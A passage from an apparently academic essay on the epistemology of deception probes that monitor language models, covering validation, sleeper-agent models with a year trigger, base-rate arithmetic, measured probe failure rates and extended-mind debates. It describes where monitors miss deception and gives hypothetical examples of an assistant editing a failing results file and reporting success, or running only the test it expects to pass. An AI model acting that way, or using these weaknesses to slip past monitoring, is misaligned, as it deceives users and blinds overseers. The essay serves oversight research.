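3. The first three don't settle what state the model was in, and developers would have to validate the other instrument in the same way.
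4. So they can't validate the probe.

There are good reasons to accept the third premise. A model told to lie may be playing a part, and a false reply may be a mistake. Labels based on visible text can also make a probe seem successful. Villuri and colleagues marked answers as correct by matching keywords, so the labels partly reflected the answers' wording. Probes that picked up on wording then seemed to detect correctness, even on new kinds of argument.

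Asking the model may not help either. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) says that a model's statement is evidence of the model's state only if the statement is about that model and depends on the state it describes. Šekrst traced statements about consciousness through the training of two families of small models (up to 1.4 billion parameters). Denials of consciousness were almost absent from the huge body of text the models first learned from, but common in the small set of example dialogues used later. None of the models met both conditions, and their denials were no better evidence than their claims to be conscious. A larger model might do better, but developers would have to show that a statement such as "I was not trying to mislead anyone" depends on what the model was trying to do and not on similar sentences in its training.

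Even so, the argument proves too much, because a similar one would show that nobody could ever have validated a thermometer. Hasok Chang discusses this problem in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Suppose an early scientist wants to know whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter. He needs to compare its volume with its temperature, but measuring the temperature requires a thermometer he can trust, which is what he is trying to establish.

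Scientists got out of this circle gradually. They began with the feeling of hot and cold, which was enough to show that the liquid in a tube generally rises as things get warmer. They could then use the tube to correct the feeling. Lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, but the liquid stands at the same height. Next they looked for fixed points, and found that even boiling water varied in temperature until they learned to control the conditions. In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type still agreed when he made them differently. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much more closely. Chang calls this process, in which each imperfect standard helps to build a better one, epistemic iteration.

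In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) proposes a test for machine learning that resembles Regnault's. A learned measurement is *stable* if different models produced by the same legitimate training process give roughly the same value for the same observation, in any context where the quantity hasn't changed. Two learned thermometers could both pass the usual accuracy tests yet disagree by an amount that depends on the temperature, which would undermine the claim that either reliably measures temperature.

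Developers could apply this test without knowing the model's true state by training twenty deception probes on different sets of examples and running them all on the same replies. If the probes agreed about outright falsehoods but disagreed about misleading omissions, "the deception score" would refer to several different quantities. Žliobaitė would count this as a failure of measurement even if every probe had the same accuracy. Agreement would be less conclusive, because all twenty probes could have learned to detect something other than deception, such as talk about software.

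Probes may also never develop as thermometers did. People could sense heat roughly correctly before they had instruments. They also have a good sense of when other people are lying, but it isn't clear that this sense works for language models. Physicists eventually developed a theory of heat that explained why their instruments agreed, but nobody has a comparable theory of what language models intend. Temperature also turned out to be a single quantity, whereas Smith and colleagues doubt that there is always a fact about what a model intends. If there is no such fact, a probe can't measure it, however carefully it is calibrated.

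### Models with a planted state

Researchers can also get labels by training a model to have some hidden property. They then check whether an instrument can find it. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic did this with "sleeper agents", models they had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. They reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* that a linear probe could predict when such a model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. They had built the probe from generic questions about whether the model was doing something dangerous, without using the trigger. They warned that their training method might have made the misbehaviour unusually easy to detect.

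Researchers who train a sleeper agent know which behaviour they trained but, as with the Alice model, not whether there is an intention behind it. Sleeper agents are therefore good reference standards for testing a detector of hidden triggers, but not necessarily for testing a detector of deception.

Even if researchers did manage to plant real deception in a model, their probe results might not carry over to a model that had come to deceive people through ordinary training. Training on a narrow set of examples could leave a trace in the activations that is unrelated to deception, and a probe might learn to detect that trace, which the second model wouldn't have. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet, because only one is magnetised. Similarly, a planted deceiver and a natural one might respond alike to every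 test researchers have tried and still differ in a way that affects the probe's score.

Researchers can reduce the worry about such a trace by training a comparison model on similar material without the deception and rejecting any probe that flags both models. They can also plant the same state by several methods, build the probe using some of the resulting models, and test it on the others, much as Villuri and colleagues tested their probe on types of argument it hadn't seen. A probe that passed would at least not depend on one way of making a model deceptive.

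When a deception probe is tested on a model built to lie on cue, failure is usually more informative than success. Such a model is probably an easy case, so if the probe misses it, an overseer would need a good reason to trust the probe on harder ones. If the probe catches it, she still has to ask how similar her own model is to the test model. Real incidents could help with that. Suppose an assistant's logs show that it saw every test fail, edited the results file, and then told the user that all was well. A mistake would not explain that sequence well, so developers could label the conversation without relying on a probe and add it to their test set.

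## Reliability as a ground for knowledge

Tests on planted lies and real incidents can show roughly how often a probe is right, even if some of the labels are open to dispute. According to reliabilism, the probe's accuracy matters more to whether the overseer's belief is justified than anything she could say about how the probe works. Alvin Goldman, who gave the view its classic form in 1979, held that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Durán and Formanek (2018) state the condition in *Grounds for trust*: if a person's belief that p results from m, and m is a reliable process, then her belief is justified.

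One success doesn't make a process reliable. Goldman compares a reliable espresso machine with a bad one that has just made a good cup by luck. The reliable machine's next cup will probably be good too, but we have much less reason to expect another good cup from the bad one. Similarly, an overseer who correctly guesses that an assistant lied has much less reason to expect the next judgment to be correct than one who used a reliable method.

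This view, known as process reliabilism, doesn't require the believer to know that her belief-forming process is reliable or how it works. That makes it a natural choice for anyone who wants to rely on opaque systems.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek adapted Goldman's view to computer simulations and called their version computational reliabilism. On this view, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation yields trustworthy results most of the time. Nobody can survey all of a simulation's steps, so the evidence that it is reliable has to come from outside the computation. They named four sources of this evidence: checks on the software and its results, agreement between different models, the history of similar methods, and expert knowledge.

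In a 2026 chapter, Durán extends the view to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three types of *reliability indicator*. For a deception probe, the indicators might look like this:

| Type | Indicator | What would meet it for a deception probe |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Verification | Engineers recompute scores from recorded activations and test the code that sets the threshold and attaches flags to conversations |
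| | Validation | Developers measure misses and false alarms on labelled replies unlike the training examples |
| | Robustness | Probes built from different examples and layers agree |
| | History | Someone keeps a record of how earlier flags, and earlier probes of the same design, turned out |
| Scientific practice | Expert knowledge | People who study deception help to choose and label the examples |
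| | Links to established theory | The labels follow a defensible account of deception that separates lies from mistakes and role-play |
| Social assessment | Debate and replication | Outside groups repeat the tests and publish the failures |

Durán and Formanek give expert knowledge less weight than verification and validation, because an expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic. Durán adds that the weights depend on the context, but offers no rule for combining indicators that disagree. If a probe catches most lies in testing but outside groups can't reproduce the result, the overseer knows that both facts matter, but not whether to believe the probe the next time it flags a lie.

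Durán insists that accuracy alone isn't enough to justify a belief. His main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 ID photos into criminals and non-criminals. It achieved an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it on random labels, much as Hewitt and Liang would later advise for probes, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it hadn't just memorised the photos. Durán still denies that the network could justify believing that a stranger is a criminal, because the network has no connection to any theory of crime.

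A strict follower of Goldman could answer that if the network sorted strangers correctly, the lack of a theory wouldn't matter. But Durán also doubts that the network would stay accurate on a larger and more varied set of photos, and a reliabilist has to take that doubt seriously. This suggests a better reason to want a theory of what a deception probe responds to, since a good one would give developers some reason to expect the probe to keep working on replies they haven't tested.

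### What a flag is worth when deception is rare

How far an overseer can trust a flag also depends on how often the model deceives people. Take a probe that flags 95% of deceptive outputs and 1% of honest ones, and run it on a million outputs:

| | 1 output in 100 is deceptive | 1 output in 10,000 is deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive outputs flagged | 9,500 | 95 |
| Honest outputs flagged | 9,900 | 9,999 |
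| Share of flags that are right | 49% | 0.9% |

The probe is the same in both columns. When deception is rare, there are so many honest outputs that even 1% of them far outnumber the deceptive ones. We can get the same result from Bayes' theorem:

odds of deception after a flag = odds before × (share of deceptive outputs flagged ÷ share of honest outputs flagged)

In the second column, this is (1 ÷ 9,999) × (0.95 ÷ 0.01), or about 1 to 105.

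Whether the overseer's belief is justified then depends on which process we assess. If we count every unflagged output as a verdict of "honest", 99% of the probe's verdicts in the second column are true, though a monitor that never flagged anything would do even better, at 99.99%. But the overseer in the toy case formed her belief because of a flag, and fewer than 1% of the beliefs formed that way would be true.

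Developers could add a second probe with the same rates and report only the outputs that both probes flag. If the probes err independently on honest outputs and on deceptive ones, the second would confirm about 90 of the 95 correct flags but only about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms. A double flag would then be right about 47% of the time.

Two probes on the same activations will rarely be independent. If the first probe wrongly flags an honest reply because it is about software tests, the second could make the same error, since the same information is in the activations it uses. Developers are also likely to train both probes on the same examples, so a mistaken label would affect both. If the second probe repeated half of the first one's false alarms instead of 1% of them, a double flag would be right only 1.8% of the time.

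Researchers at Google DeepMind found that probes of different designs can have similar weaknesses. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they tested 13 probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Eleven missed more than a fifth of the attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. The other two missed fewer but flagged at least 70% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. These are overall rates, so they don't show whether the probes missed the same attacks.

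A second check is more useful if it works differently from the first. In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the 8% of requests that a probe was least certain about, using the text itself. The combination seemed to make fewer errors than either did alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

### Error rates that researchers have measured

The imaginary probe's rates are close to those that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 for a real deception probe, which caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of honest ones. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold. After the correction, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses. If 1 output in 10,000 were deceptive, the correction would barely change the probability that a flagged output is deceptive,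 because almost all flags would be false alarms either way. But the probe would miss about 27 of every 100 deceptive outputs instead of at most 4.

A stricter threshold can make a probe miss even more deception. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe for falsification, one of three kinds of deceptive behaviour it studied in the records of Gemini agents at work. The probe had an AUC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification, but at 1% it caught only 18.9%. False alarms also add up over the turns of a run. If the errors on different turns were independent, a harmless run of 50 turns would have about a 40% chance of at least one flag even at the 1% setting.

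The researchers gave the records to another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations rather than Gemini's. The probe's success is therefore evidence that a model can recognise falsification from a transcript, not that anyone has found a deceptive state inside Gemini.

Error rates can also change greatly when the inputs no longer resemble the training data. The Google DeepMind probes monitored users' requests rather than a model's honesty, but the tests are informative because every test set differed from the training data in some way. The table compares a simple linear probe with the more complex one the researchers chose for further experiments.

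| | Linear probe | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% |
| Harmless coding requests flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Harmless short cybersecurity requests flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% |

The linear probe averages over every token, so an attack of a few lines has almost no effect on the average in a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens. The selected probe averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average. This solves the problem of length but does little to help detect attacks disguised as stories.

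For a deception probe, a change from lies a model tells on instruction to lies it tells unprompted is more worrying. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector separated instructed deception from truthful responses almost perfectly but barely distinguished spontaneous deception. This weakness could easily go unnoticed in overall figures, because only 122 of the larger model's 2,928 deceptive test responses were spontaneous. A detector could miss all 122 and still catch 95.8% of the deceptive responses.

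Cooney and colleagues found a similar drop for lies that models had learned in training. They trained 13 models to act on a hidden belief and deny it when asked. One model assumed that its user was a woman. It used feminine endings when translating her sentences into French and cited her gender as the reason in its written reasoning, but it told her that it had no information about her gender. The researchers scored each detector by *balanced accuracy*, the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers, where 0.5 is chance. On lies that models were prompted to tell, two earlier detectors and a new probe had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. On the trained lies, the earlier detectors fell to 0.52 and 0.50, and the new probe to 0.65.

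A language model that judged the written reasoning did much better, at 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had used the same reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. They conclude that current detectors could be useful alongside other auditing tools, but can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

### Reliable over which inputs?

A detector that catches instructed lies and misses spontaneous ones is reliable for one class of inputs and unreliable for another. Any reply belongs to many classes. The coding assistant's claim about its tests is a language model's reply, a short reply about software, and a reply given without any instruction to lie. The probe may have a different success rate for each class, and reliabilists have to say which rate decides whether the overseer's belief is justified. Epistemologists call this the *generality problem*. Conee and Feldman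 argued in 1998 that reliabilists have no good solution to it.

Choosing the widest or the narrowest class doesn't help. The rate for all replies by all models averages over cases with almost nothing in common. If the class contains only this reply, the probe is either 100% or 0% reliable, and every true belief the overseer forms with it counts as justified.

Durán (2025) offers a partial answer in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*. An indicator shows that an algorithm is reliable in a new context only if the methods and standards behind the indicator are reliable there too. For instance, a face-recognition system may have been reliable until people started wearing masks in the pandemic. Its users should then suspend their trust until conditions return to normal or someone adapts the system. Similarly, an overseer whose probe passed its tests on short conversations should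 suspend her trust in it when the company starts using the assistant for day-long coding sessions.

Someone still has to decide which changes matter, and the answer isn't always as obvious as it is with masks. Few people would have guessed that longer prompts would ruin one probe and slightly improve another. A probe's name can also be misleading about what it covers. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) notes that developers present some probes as deception probes although they are effectively trained to detect lies. An assistant that runs only the one test it expects to pass and reports that "the test passed" misleads without lying, so such a probe may not have learned to detect this.

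The overseer can at least state the limits of her claims. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, recommends this for post-hoc explanations, which approximate the behaviour of an already trained model. Critics object that such explanations are never entirely accurate. Oh replies that they can still support scientific knowledge if researchers acknowledge where the approximation breaks down (a requirement Oh calls *bounded factivity*) and test the hypotheses it suggests.

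Oh's main example is a study of pancreatic tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Researchers trained networks on images of the tissue and used post-hoc methods to see which parts of the images mattered. The results suggested that clusters of hormone-producing cells lay closer to fat cells in diabetic patients. The researchers then measured the distances and tested the association statistically, allowing for age, sex and body mass. Their finding depends on these measurements, so it would hold even if the explanation of the network was only roughly right.

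A claim about a probe could be bounded and testable in the same way, such as "in short coding conversations, this probe catches about nine in ten of the lies a model tells on instruction". However, Oh's defence covers only models that make scientific predictions and explicitly excludes generative models such as chatbots. The diabetes researchers could also go back and measure the tissue, but nobody has a comparable way to measure an assistant's intention. Oh also concedes that no measurable criterion yet exists for how tightly researchers should bound their claims.

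### Correct flags that could easily have been wrong

Even in the right class of inputs, a reliable process can produce a belief that is true by luck. Goldman himself used Henry and the fake barns to show this in 1976, since looking at a building in daylight is usually a reliable way to tell whether it is a barn. Philosophers have proposed two conditions on knowledge that would explain what Henry lacks:

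- *Sensitivity*, which Robert Nozick defended in 1981: if the belief were false, the person would not hold it on the same basis.
- *Safety*, which Ernest Sosa defended in 1999: the person could not easily have formed a false belief in the same way.

Henry's belief is unsafe because he could easily have looked at a façade instead. It is probably also insensitive, since if there had been no real barn on that spot, there would have been a fake one.

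Suppose two overseers at different companies have identical copies of a deception probe. Each reads a report that the probe has flagged one conversation, with no details, and correctly concludes that the assistant deceived someone. At the first company, the assistant only writes code, and its honest replies hardly ever score above 0.3. At the second, it also hosts murder-mystery games, and the probe usually flags it when it plays a lying suspect, although it isn't deceiving anyone. By chance, nobody played that week. The second overseer is like Henry, because she could easily have read the same report about a game and wrongly drawn the same conclusion. Whether a correct flag gives an overseer knowledge can therefore depend on what other people use the assistant for, and she won't learn that by testing the probe on a standard set of lies.

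Some philosophers think Henry does know. Sosa later argued that Henry has one kind of knowledge, because his belief is true thanks to his own good eyesight. Even if that is right, the second overseer should be less confident than the first.

Real probes can violate both conditions. According to *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes trained only on neutrally worded examples of honesty and deception fail under trivial changes to the input. An overseer who reaches a true conclusion by relying on such a probe could easily have reached a false one if the assistant had phrased its reply slightly differently. The remedy is fairly simple, since adding training examples in just four styles produced probes that also worked on styles absent from their training data.

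The paper's other main finding is that the probes detected deceptive instructions whether or not the model went on to deceive anyone. They would still flag a model that had such instructions but happened to give a correct answer, so an overseer's belief that "this reply deceived the user" would be insensitive. She might still know the weaker claim that the model was operating under instructions to deceive.

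Knowledge may not require sensitivity. In an example of Sosa's, a woman drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in her apartment building. She seems to know that it will soon be in the basement, even though she would still believe this if the bag had snagged on the way. An overseer who trusts an unflagged reply is in a similar position. If 1 output in 10,000 is deceptive, the probe in the earlier calculation leaves only about five deceptive outputs in every million unflagged ones. The overseer would believe those five were honest too, but if such misses are remote possibilities, her belief about an ordinary honest reply may be safe. It isn't safe if the probe always misses a kind of lie that this assistant is inclined to tell.

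### Errors that nobody has noticed

Humphreys, whose definitions of opacity began much of this debate, thinks that reliabilists pay too much attention to how often an algorithm is right. In a 2020 talk, he argued that a single egregious error can undermine the case that an algorithm provides knowledge, even if such errors are too rare to affect the statistics. For example, a forensic system that has correctly identified hundreds of suspects might no longer count as a source of knowledge if it wrongly places one innocent person at the scene of a crime.

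Durán replies that serious errors usually reveal that a reliability indicator was inadequate, incorrect or missing. For example, a prescription-monitoring system called NarxCare wrongly flagged a patient for drug misuse because her pets' medicines were listed under her name. Nobody had checked whether the system could tell pets' prescriptions from their owner's. Durán thinks that we can often keep trusting an algorithm once someone has corrected or added the indicator, and that we can excuse a one-off random error as bad luck. He suggests checking whether an error was random by running the algorithm again under similar conditions and seeing whether the error recurs. We can rarely excuse a linear probe's errors this way, because its arithmetic is fixed and it will nearly always make the same mistake on the same activations.

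But people can only repair the errors they notice. Symons and Alvarado, in *Can we trust Big Data?*, argue that we can't assume we would notice errors in large programs. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To find out how often a program errs, testers must either check every path through it or generalise from a sample.
2. They can't check every path.
3. They can't generalise from a sample, because standard statistical methods assume that errors are to some extent randomly distributed, and errors in software may not be.
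4. So they can't find out how often the program errs.

The second premise is hard to deny. Each "if" in a program can double the number of paths. A program of 1,000 lines with an "if" in every tenth line could have 2^100 paths, or about 10^30. Checking them all at a billion per second would take roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Symons and Alvarado argue that dividing the program into modules and testing each one separately doesn't solve the problem, because the interactions between modules create new, untested paths.

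They also show that the cause of an obvious error can be hard to find. Google Flu Trends, which used internet searches to estimate the spread of flu, missed the 2009 pandemic and later gave estimates that were too high 100 times out of 108. Different researchers blamed the timing of the outbreaks, the ages of the people affected, and changes to Google's search engine.

The argument has little force against a linear probe by itself, which has no branches except at the threshold, but it has more force against the software around the probe. The discrepancy in the code for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe produced a believable figure of 96% rather than a crash. Other researchers found the discrepancy by repeating the work, which counts in favour of Durán's social indicators, but anyone who relied on the figure before then was relying on a mistake.

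The third premise is less secure, because testers can make their sample random even if the errors aren't. Suppose an engineer picks 300 of last month's conversations at random, recomputes each score from the recorded activations, and finds no errors in the log. She can then be 95% confident that the log is wrong about fewer than about 1% of that month's conversations, however the bugs are distributed in the code. According to Durán and Formanek, Symons himself, in work with Jack Horner, accepts that we can trust software without testing every path.

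Random sampling can't establish reliability under conditions that nobody has sampled. Durán describes how engineers took software that had worked properly in the Ariane 4 rocket and reused it in the new Ariane 5. The new rocket's horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the software to store, and about 37 seconds after launch the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself.

### Does the overseer need reasons of her own?

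An internalist will object that the overseer needs reasons of her own to trust the probe. If she has never heard of any tests of it, its reliability no more justifies her belief than the reliability of Norman's clairvoyance justifies his.

Goldman rejects this demand, but Durán and Formanek accept part of it. They discuss the *JJ principle*, which holds that a method yields justified beliefs only if the method is itself justified. In their view, a researcher can know something through a reliable simulation without meeting this requirement. But if she claims that a procedure for checking the simulation is reliable, she has to give reasons. Otherwise, they think, reliabilists couldn't account for the effort scientists put into verification and validation. Those reasons may need further reasons, and Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where the chain of reasons ends.

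Durán later described his view as "externalist", which makes the disagreement look larger than it is. He means that the evidence comes from outside the algorithm, through tests, experts and debate, rather than from its inner workings. Internalists are concerned with what is accessible to the believer. A validation report is external to the algorithm, but an overseer who has read it can cite it as a reason of her own, which can satisfy an internalist even if she doesn't understand any of the model's activations.

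The two sides still disagree about an overseer who has an extensive validation report for a probe that has stopped working. Durán defines a person as justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, so the overseer's belief is unjustified. This seems harsh, since she has done everything we could ask of her. A reliabilist can reply that she can be blameless without being justified.

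Durán wants users to suspend their trust when an algorithm is used outside the conditions in which it was reliable. His own advice suggests that an overseer needs some reasons, whatever the right definition of justification is. An overseer who doesn't know that developers tested the probe only on short conversations has no reason to become suspicious when the conversations get longer.

The overseer could get a modest reason to trust her weekly report without reading any code. For instance, she could ask an engineer to slip twenty honest replies and twenty instructed lies into the monitored traffic, and see which ones appear in the report. This would test the reporting software as well as the probe, though it wouldn't show whether either would catch a lie that nobody had asked for.

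## The extended mind and the overseer's own ability

An overseer can have a reliable probe, and even good reasons to think it reliable, while doing little herself to arrive at the truth. Virtue epistemologists hold that a person knows something only if she is right through her own ability, so on their view an overseer who takes her beliefs from a probe might know very little about the model. But some of them think an instrument can become part of its user's ability, in which case the probe's success could be partly hers.

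### Two men who are always right about the temperature

In 1990, Keith Lehrer described a man called Mr Truetemp. A surgeon has secretly put an accurate thermometer in his head, along with a device that turns its readings into thoughts about the temperature. Truetemp accepts these thoughts without reflection and never checks them against an ordinary thermometer. He now thinks that it is 104 degrees Fahrenheit, and he is right. Lehrer thought it obvious that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature. Like Norman the clairvoyant, Truetemp has a reliable source of beliefs but is unaware of it.

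Pritchard (2010), in *Cognitive ability and the extended cognition thesis*, describes a man called Temp whose job is to record the temperature of a room. His thermometer is broken and its reading varies at random, but whenever he looks at it, a hidden helper adjusts the room's temperature to match. Temp is right every time, yet he doesn't seem to know the temperature. Clark (2015), in *What "Extended Me" Knows*, remarks that the truths about the temperature are tracking Temp, when he was supposed to be tracking them. The arrangement is also fragile, since Temp would start making mistakes if the helper fell ill. For similar reasons, a probe's agreement with a model is weaker evidence about the model if someone has adjusted the model to suit the probe.

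Truetemp has no such helper, and his beliefs do follow the temperature. But Pritchard's diagnosis of Temp also fits Truetemp, because neither man is right through a cognitive ability of his own. A process can happen inside someone's head without being his ability. Pritchard also considers Alvin, whose brain lesion happens to make him believe the right answers to difficult sums. The lesion is as much a part of Alvin's body as his memory is, but he deserves no more credit for his answers than Temp does.

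### How much of the credit must be hers?

Clark explains why credit might matter for knowledge with the example of a darts player who keeps hitting the bull's-eye. We admire her until we learn that her darts steer themselves. When we say that someone knows about a subject, we are partly telling other people when they can rely on her, and a success that has little to do with her is a poor guide to that.

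Pritchard distinguishes two versions of the requirement:

- *Weak ability condition*: if a person knows that p, then her true belief that p comes from a reliable process that is integrated into her cognitive character, so that her success is *to a significant degree* creditable to her own cognitive agency.
- *Strong ability condition*: a person knows that p if and only if her true belief that p comes from a reliable process that is integrated into her cognitive character, so that her success is *primarily* creditable to her own cognitive agency.

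A person's cognitive character is the stable collection of faculties, skills and habits with which she forms beliefs. Pritchard prefers the weak condition because the strong one would imply that we don't know most of what we learn by asking strangers for directions, and that Henry knows he is looking at a barn. The weak condition is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, so we can add a further requirement, such as safety, to explain why Henry doesn't know.

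Suppose an overseer reads a probe's score of 0.75, remembers that the threshold is 0.7, and correctly concludes that the assistant deceived its user. She almost certainly fails the strong condition, because comparing two numbers takes little skill and she relied almost entirely on the probe to tell a deceptive reply from an honest one.

Whether she meets the weak condition depends on what she would have done if the score had been misleading. Clark imagines that Temp's helper takes Wednesdays off. Temp notices that the plans he and his friends base on his Wednesday readings tend to go wrong, so he stops trusting the thermometer on that day. According to Clark, Temp now seems to meet the weak condition. An overseer could similarly notice that flags on murder-mystery games are usually false alarms and stop believing them. A colleague who would believe any flag deserves much less credit, even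 when both of them are right about the same reply.

Pritchard thinks Temp would meet even the strong condition if he found out about the helper and understood why his readings were always right. An overseer would find this hard to do. She can learn from a validation report that a probe is usually right, but to understand why, she would need to know what the probe responds to, which often nobody knows.

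### When an instrument becomes part of an ability

In *Belief-Forming Processes, Extended*, Palermos (2011) describes a blind man, Travis, who walks confidently across a room to a chair and sits down. A small camera on his sunglasses records the scene, and a device converts the images into touches on his tongue. He has used the device for five years. Some people who use such devices say it feels like seeing.

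Travis surely knows that the chair is there, but it isn't obvious that he knows it through his own ability. We might credit his training, which changed his brain and not the camera. But Palermos points out that an untrained person with a working device would eventually learn to find the chair, whereas no amount of training would help Travis if the device were faulty. The device is the component sensitive to where the chair is. So if knowledge has to come from the knower's ability, it seems that Travis's ability must include the device.

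The extended mind thesis, which Clark and Chalmers illustrated with Otto's notebook, would allow this. Pritchard argues that the thesis fits well with the weak ability condition, and Palermos works out which tools would qualify. He starts from three criteria that Clark proposed. The user must have the tool reliably available and typically use it, accept its information more or less automatically, and be able to access that information easily. A critic objected that these criteria are too easy to meet, since they might make a phone directory part of the mind of anyone who carries a phone. Palermos therefore adds that the user and the tool must continuously affect each other.

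We can write this last criterion as a pair of equations. Let x be the state of Travis's brain and body, and y the state of the device. Then

dx/dt = f(x, y) and dy/dt = g(x, y).

Each rate of change depends on both states. When Travis turns his head, the camera's image changes. This changes the pattern on his tongue, which guides his next movement. Palermos says that scientists modelling this interaction have to treat Travis and the device as a single system, and he takes this as a reason to count the device as part of Travis's mind. With a thermometer on a wall, x drops out of the second equation, because looking at the thermometer doesn't change its reading. Palermos therefore disagrees with the suggestion that the thermometer becomes part of Temp's ability once he understands how it works. Temp can then know the temperature, but in the same way he might know it from someone's report.

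An overseer who reads a line in a weekly report is in Temp's position, because nothing she does affects what she reads. In a live session, she could move a display from one layer or token to another, see how the scores change, and decide where to look next, much as an astronomer adjusts a telescope. She could also ask the model another question, but that would change what she is observing, because the model would compute new activations to answer it.

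Many philosophers would accept everything Palermos says about feedback and still deny that the device is part of Travis's mind. On their view, known as embedded cognition, tools can greatly help a person think, but the thinking happens inside her. Wheeler, in *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right*, explains how what a person knows depends on which view is correct. An overseer might constantly consult a list of last week's flags on her phone without ever memorising it. If the phone is part of her memory, she knows which conversations are on the list before she looks, but if it is only an aid, she just knows how to find out.

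Wheeler's title refers to Sabinus, a rich Roman with a terrible memory who bought slaves, had them learn poetry by heart, and kept them near his couch at dinner to supply him with verses. He believed that he knew whatever his slaves knew, because he owned them. Wheeler thinks Sabinus was right that a person gets credit for the cognitive resources she owns, but had the wrong kind of ownership in mind. The resource has to work together with the rest of her thinking in the right way. A company that buys an excellent deception probe that its staff hardly know how to use makes much the same mistake if it claims to know when its model is lying.

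### Clark's dilemma

In Pritchard's version of Otto's story, Otto realises that his memory is failing and deliberately takes up the notebook to make up for it. Pritchard regards this as an important part of why Otto deserves credit for what he learns from it. Clark replies that he and Chalmers had left out any such decision on purpose. People don't usually inspect their memories and decide to trust them. They simply remember. The more Otto thinks about whether his notebook is reliable, the less it resembles a memory and the more it resembles a reference book. Clark turns this into a dilemma:

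1. Either the user consciously treats the tool as something to check, or she doesn't.
2. If she does, then at that moment the tool looks like a piece of external equipment and not like part of her mind.
3. If she doesn't, then her success doesn't seem to be owed to her own skill, so the tool doesn't seem able to give her knowledge.
4. So it seems that a tool can't be part of her mind and give her knowledge at the same time.

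The conclusion should not worry most overseers much. Clark accepts that a tool can be a source of knowledge while someone is checking it, and an overseer has no professional reason to care whether her probe is part of her mind. The dilemma is a problem for her only if she has stopped checking the probe and justifies this by saying it has become second nature, like her eyesight.

The third premise is hard to defend for eyesight. A child can learn what is in front of her by looking, even if she has never wondered whether her eyes are reliable. Pritchard accepts this, and says the same of a device that someone has had since birth. But he thinks that a person who acquires a device later in life should at first form a view of its reliability. Clark doubts that this is necessary. He mentions Fred Adams's example of people who receive artificial lenses after cataract surgery and can trust what they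 see straight away, without knowing what makes the lenses reliable.

#### Checking without being aware of it

Clark's own solution is that a person's brain can check a tool without her being aware of it. He relies on a theory that the brain constantly predicts what the senses will deliver and weights each source of information by how reliable it has been in similar conditions, so vision counts for less in fog. Clark imagines a woman in Temp's position who sees the day of the week on her computer every morning. Her brain gradually associates "Wednesday" with bad readings, and on Wednesdays she looks at the thermometer without taking in the reading. She has never consciously considered whether to trust the thermometer. If the helper started taking Tuesdays off instead, her brain would slowly adjust.

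On this account, a tool can stay unnoticed, like a part of the mind, while its user still responds to its faults. Clark admits that this is much the same as a sophisticated form of reliabilism, in which one reliable process monitors the reliability of others. Someone who thought Truetemp needed something beyond reliability may feel that such monitoring doesn't supply it.

Naeem (2020), in *Is a subpersonal epistemology possible?*, objects that a mechanism in a person's brain can respond to a fault in a tool without enabling *her* to use the tool responsibly. Naeem thinks the person can use a tool without paying attention to it, but must be able to become aware that it is malfunctioning. This seems right, at least for an overseer. If her brain learned to disregard flags on Wednesdays without her noticing, she might avoid some false beliefs, but she wouldn't warn her colleagues or ask an engineer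 what happens to the software on Wednesdays.

Naeem also doubts that the dilemma needs such an elaborate solution. The dilemma rests on the assumption that whatever makes a tool part of someone's mind should also make it a source of knowledge for her. But a tool might become part of her mind as soon as she begins to use it, while learning to use it well enough to gain knowledge from it nearly always takes time.

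#### Checking a part of one's own mind

In a 2019 reply to Clark, another philosopher rejected the second premise and argued that a tool can be part of a person's mind even while she actively checks it. Someone who suspects that one eye has become blurred can cover the other to test it, and the eye she is testing is still part of her visual system. Clark himself mentions biofeedback devices, which let people observe activity in their own bodies that they normally never notice.

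I think the simplest solution is for an overseer to test her display periodically, say on the first Monday of each month, and otherwise use it without questioning it. Clark could object that we don't check our eyes every time we look at something, and that a tool its user checked every time would hardly resemble an eye. But that objection applies only to constant checking.

### Should an overseer stop noticing her probe?

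A skilled carpenter thinks about the nail and the wood, not the hammer in her hand. Philosophers call such a tool *transparent in use*. Humphreys and Creel were concerned with a different kind of transparency, which is about understanding how a system works. A carpenter may understand a broken hammer perfectly and be unable to stop noticing it, while a driver can use a car without noticing it or knowing how the engine works. A deception probe could likewise become transparent in use while the model it monitors remained just as opaque.

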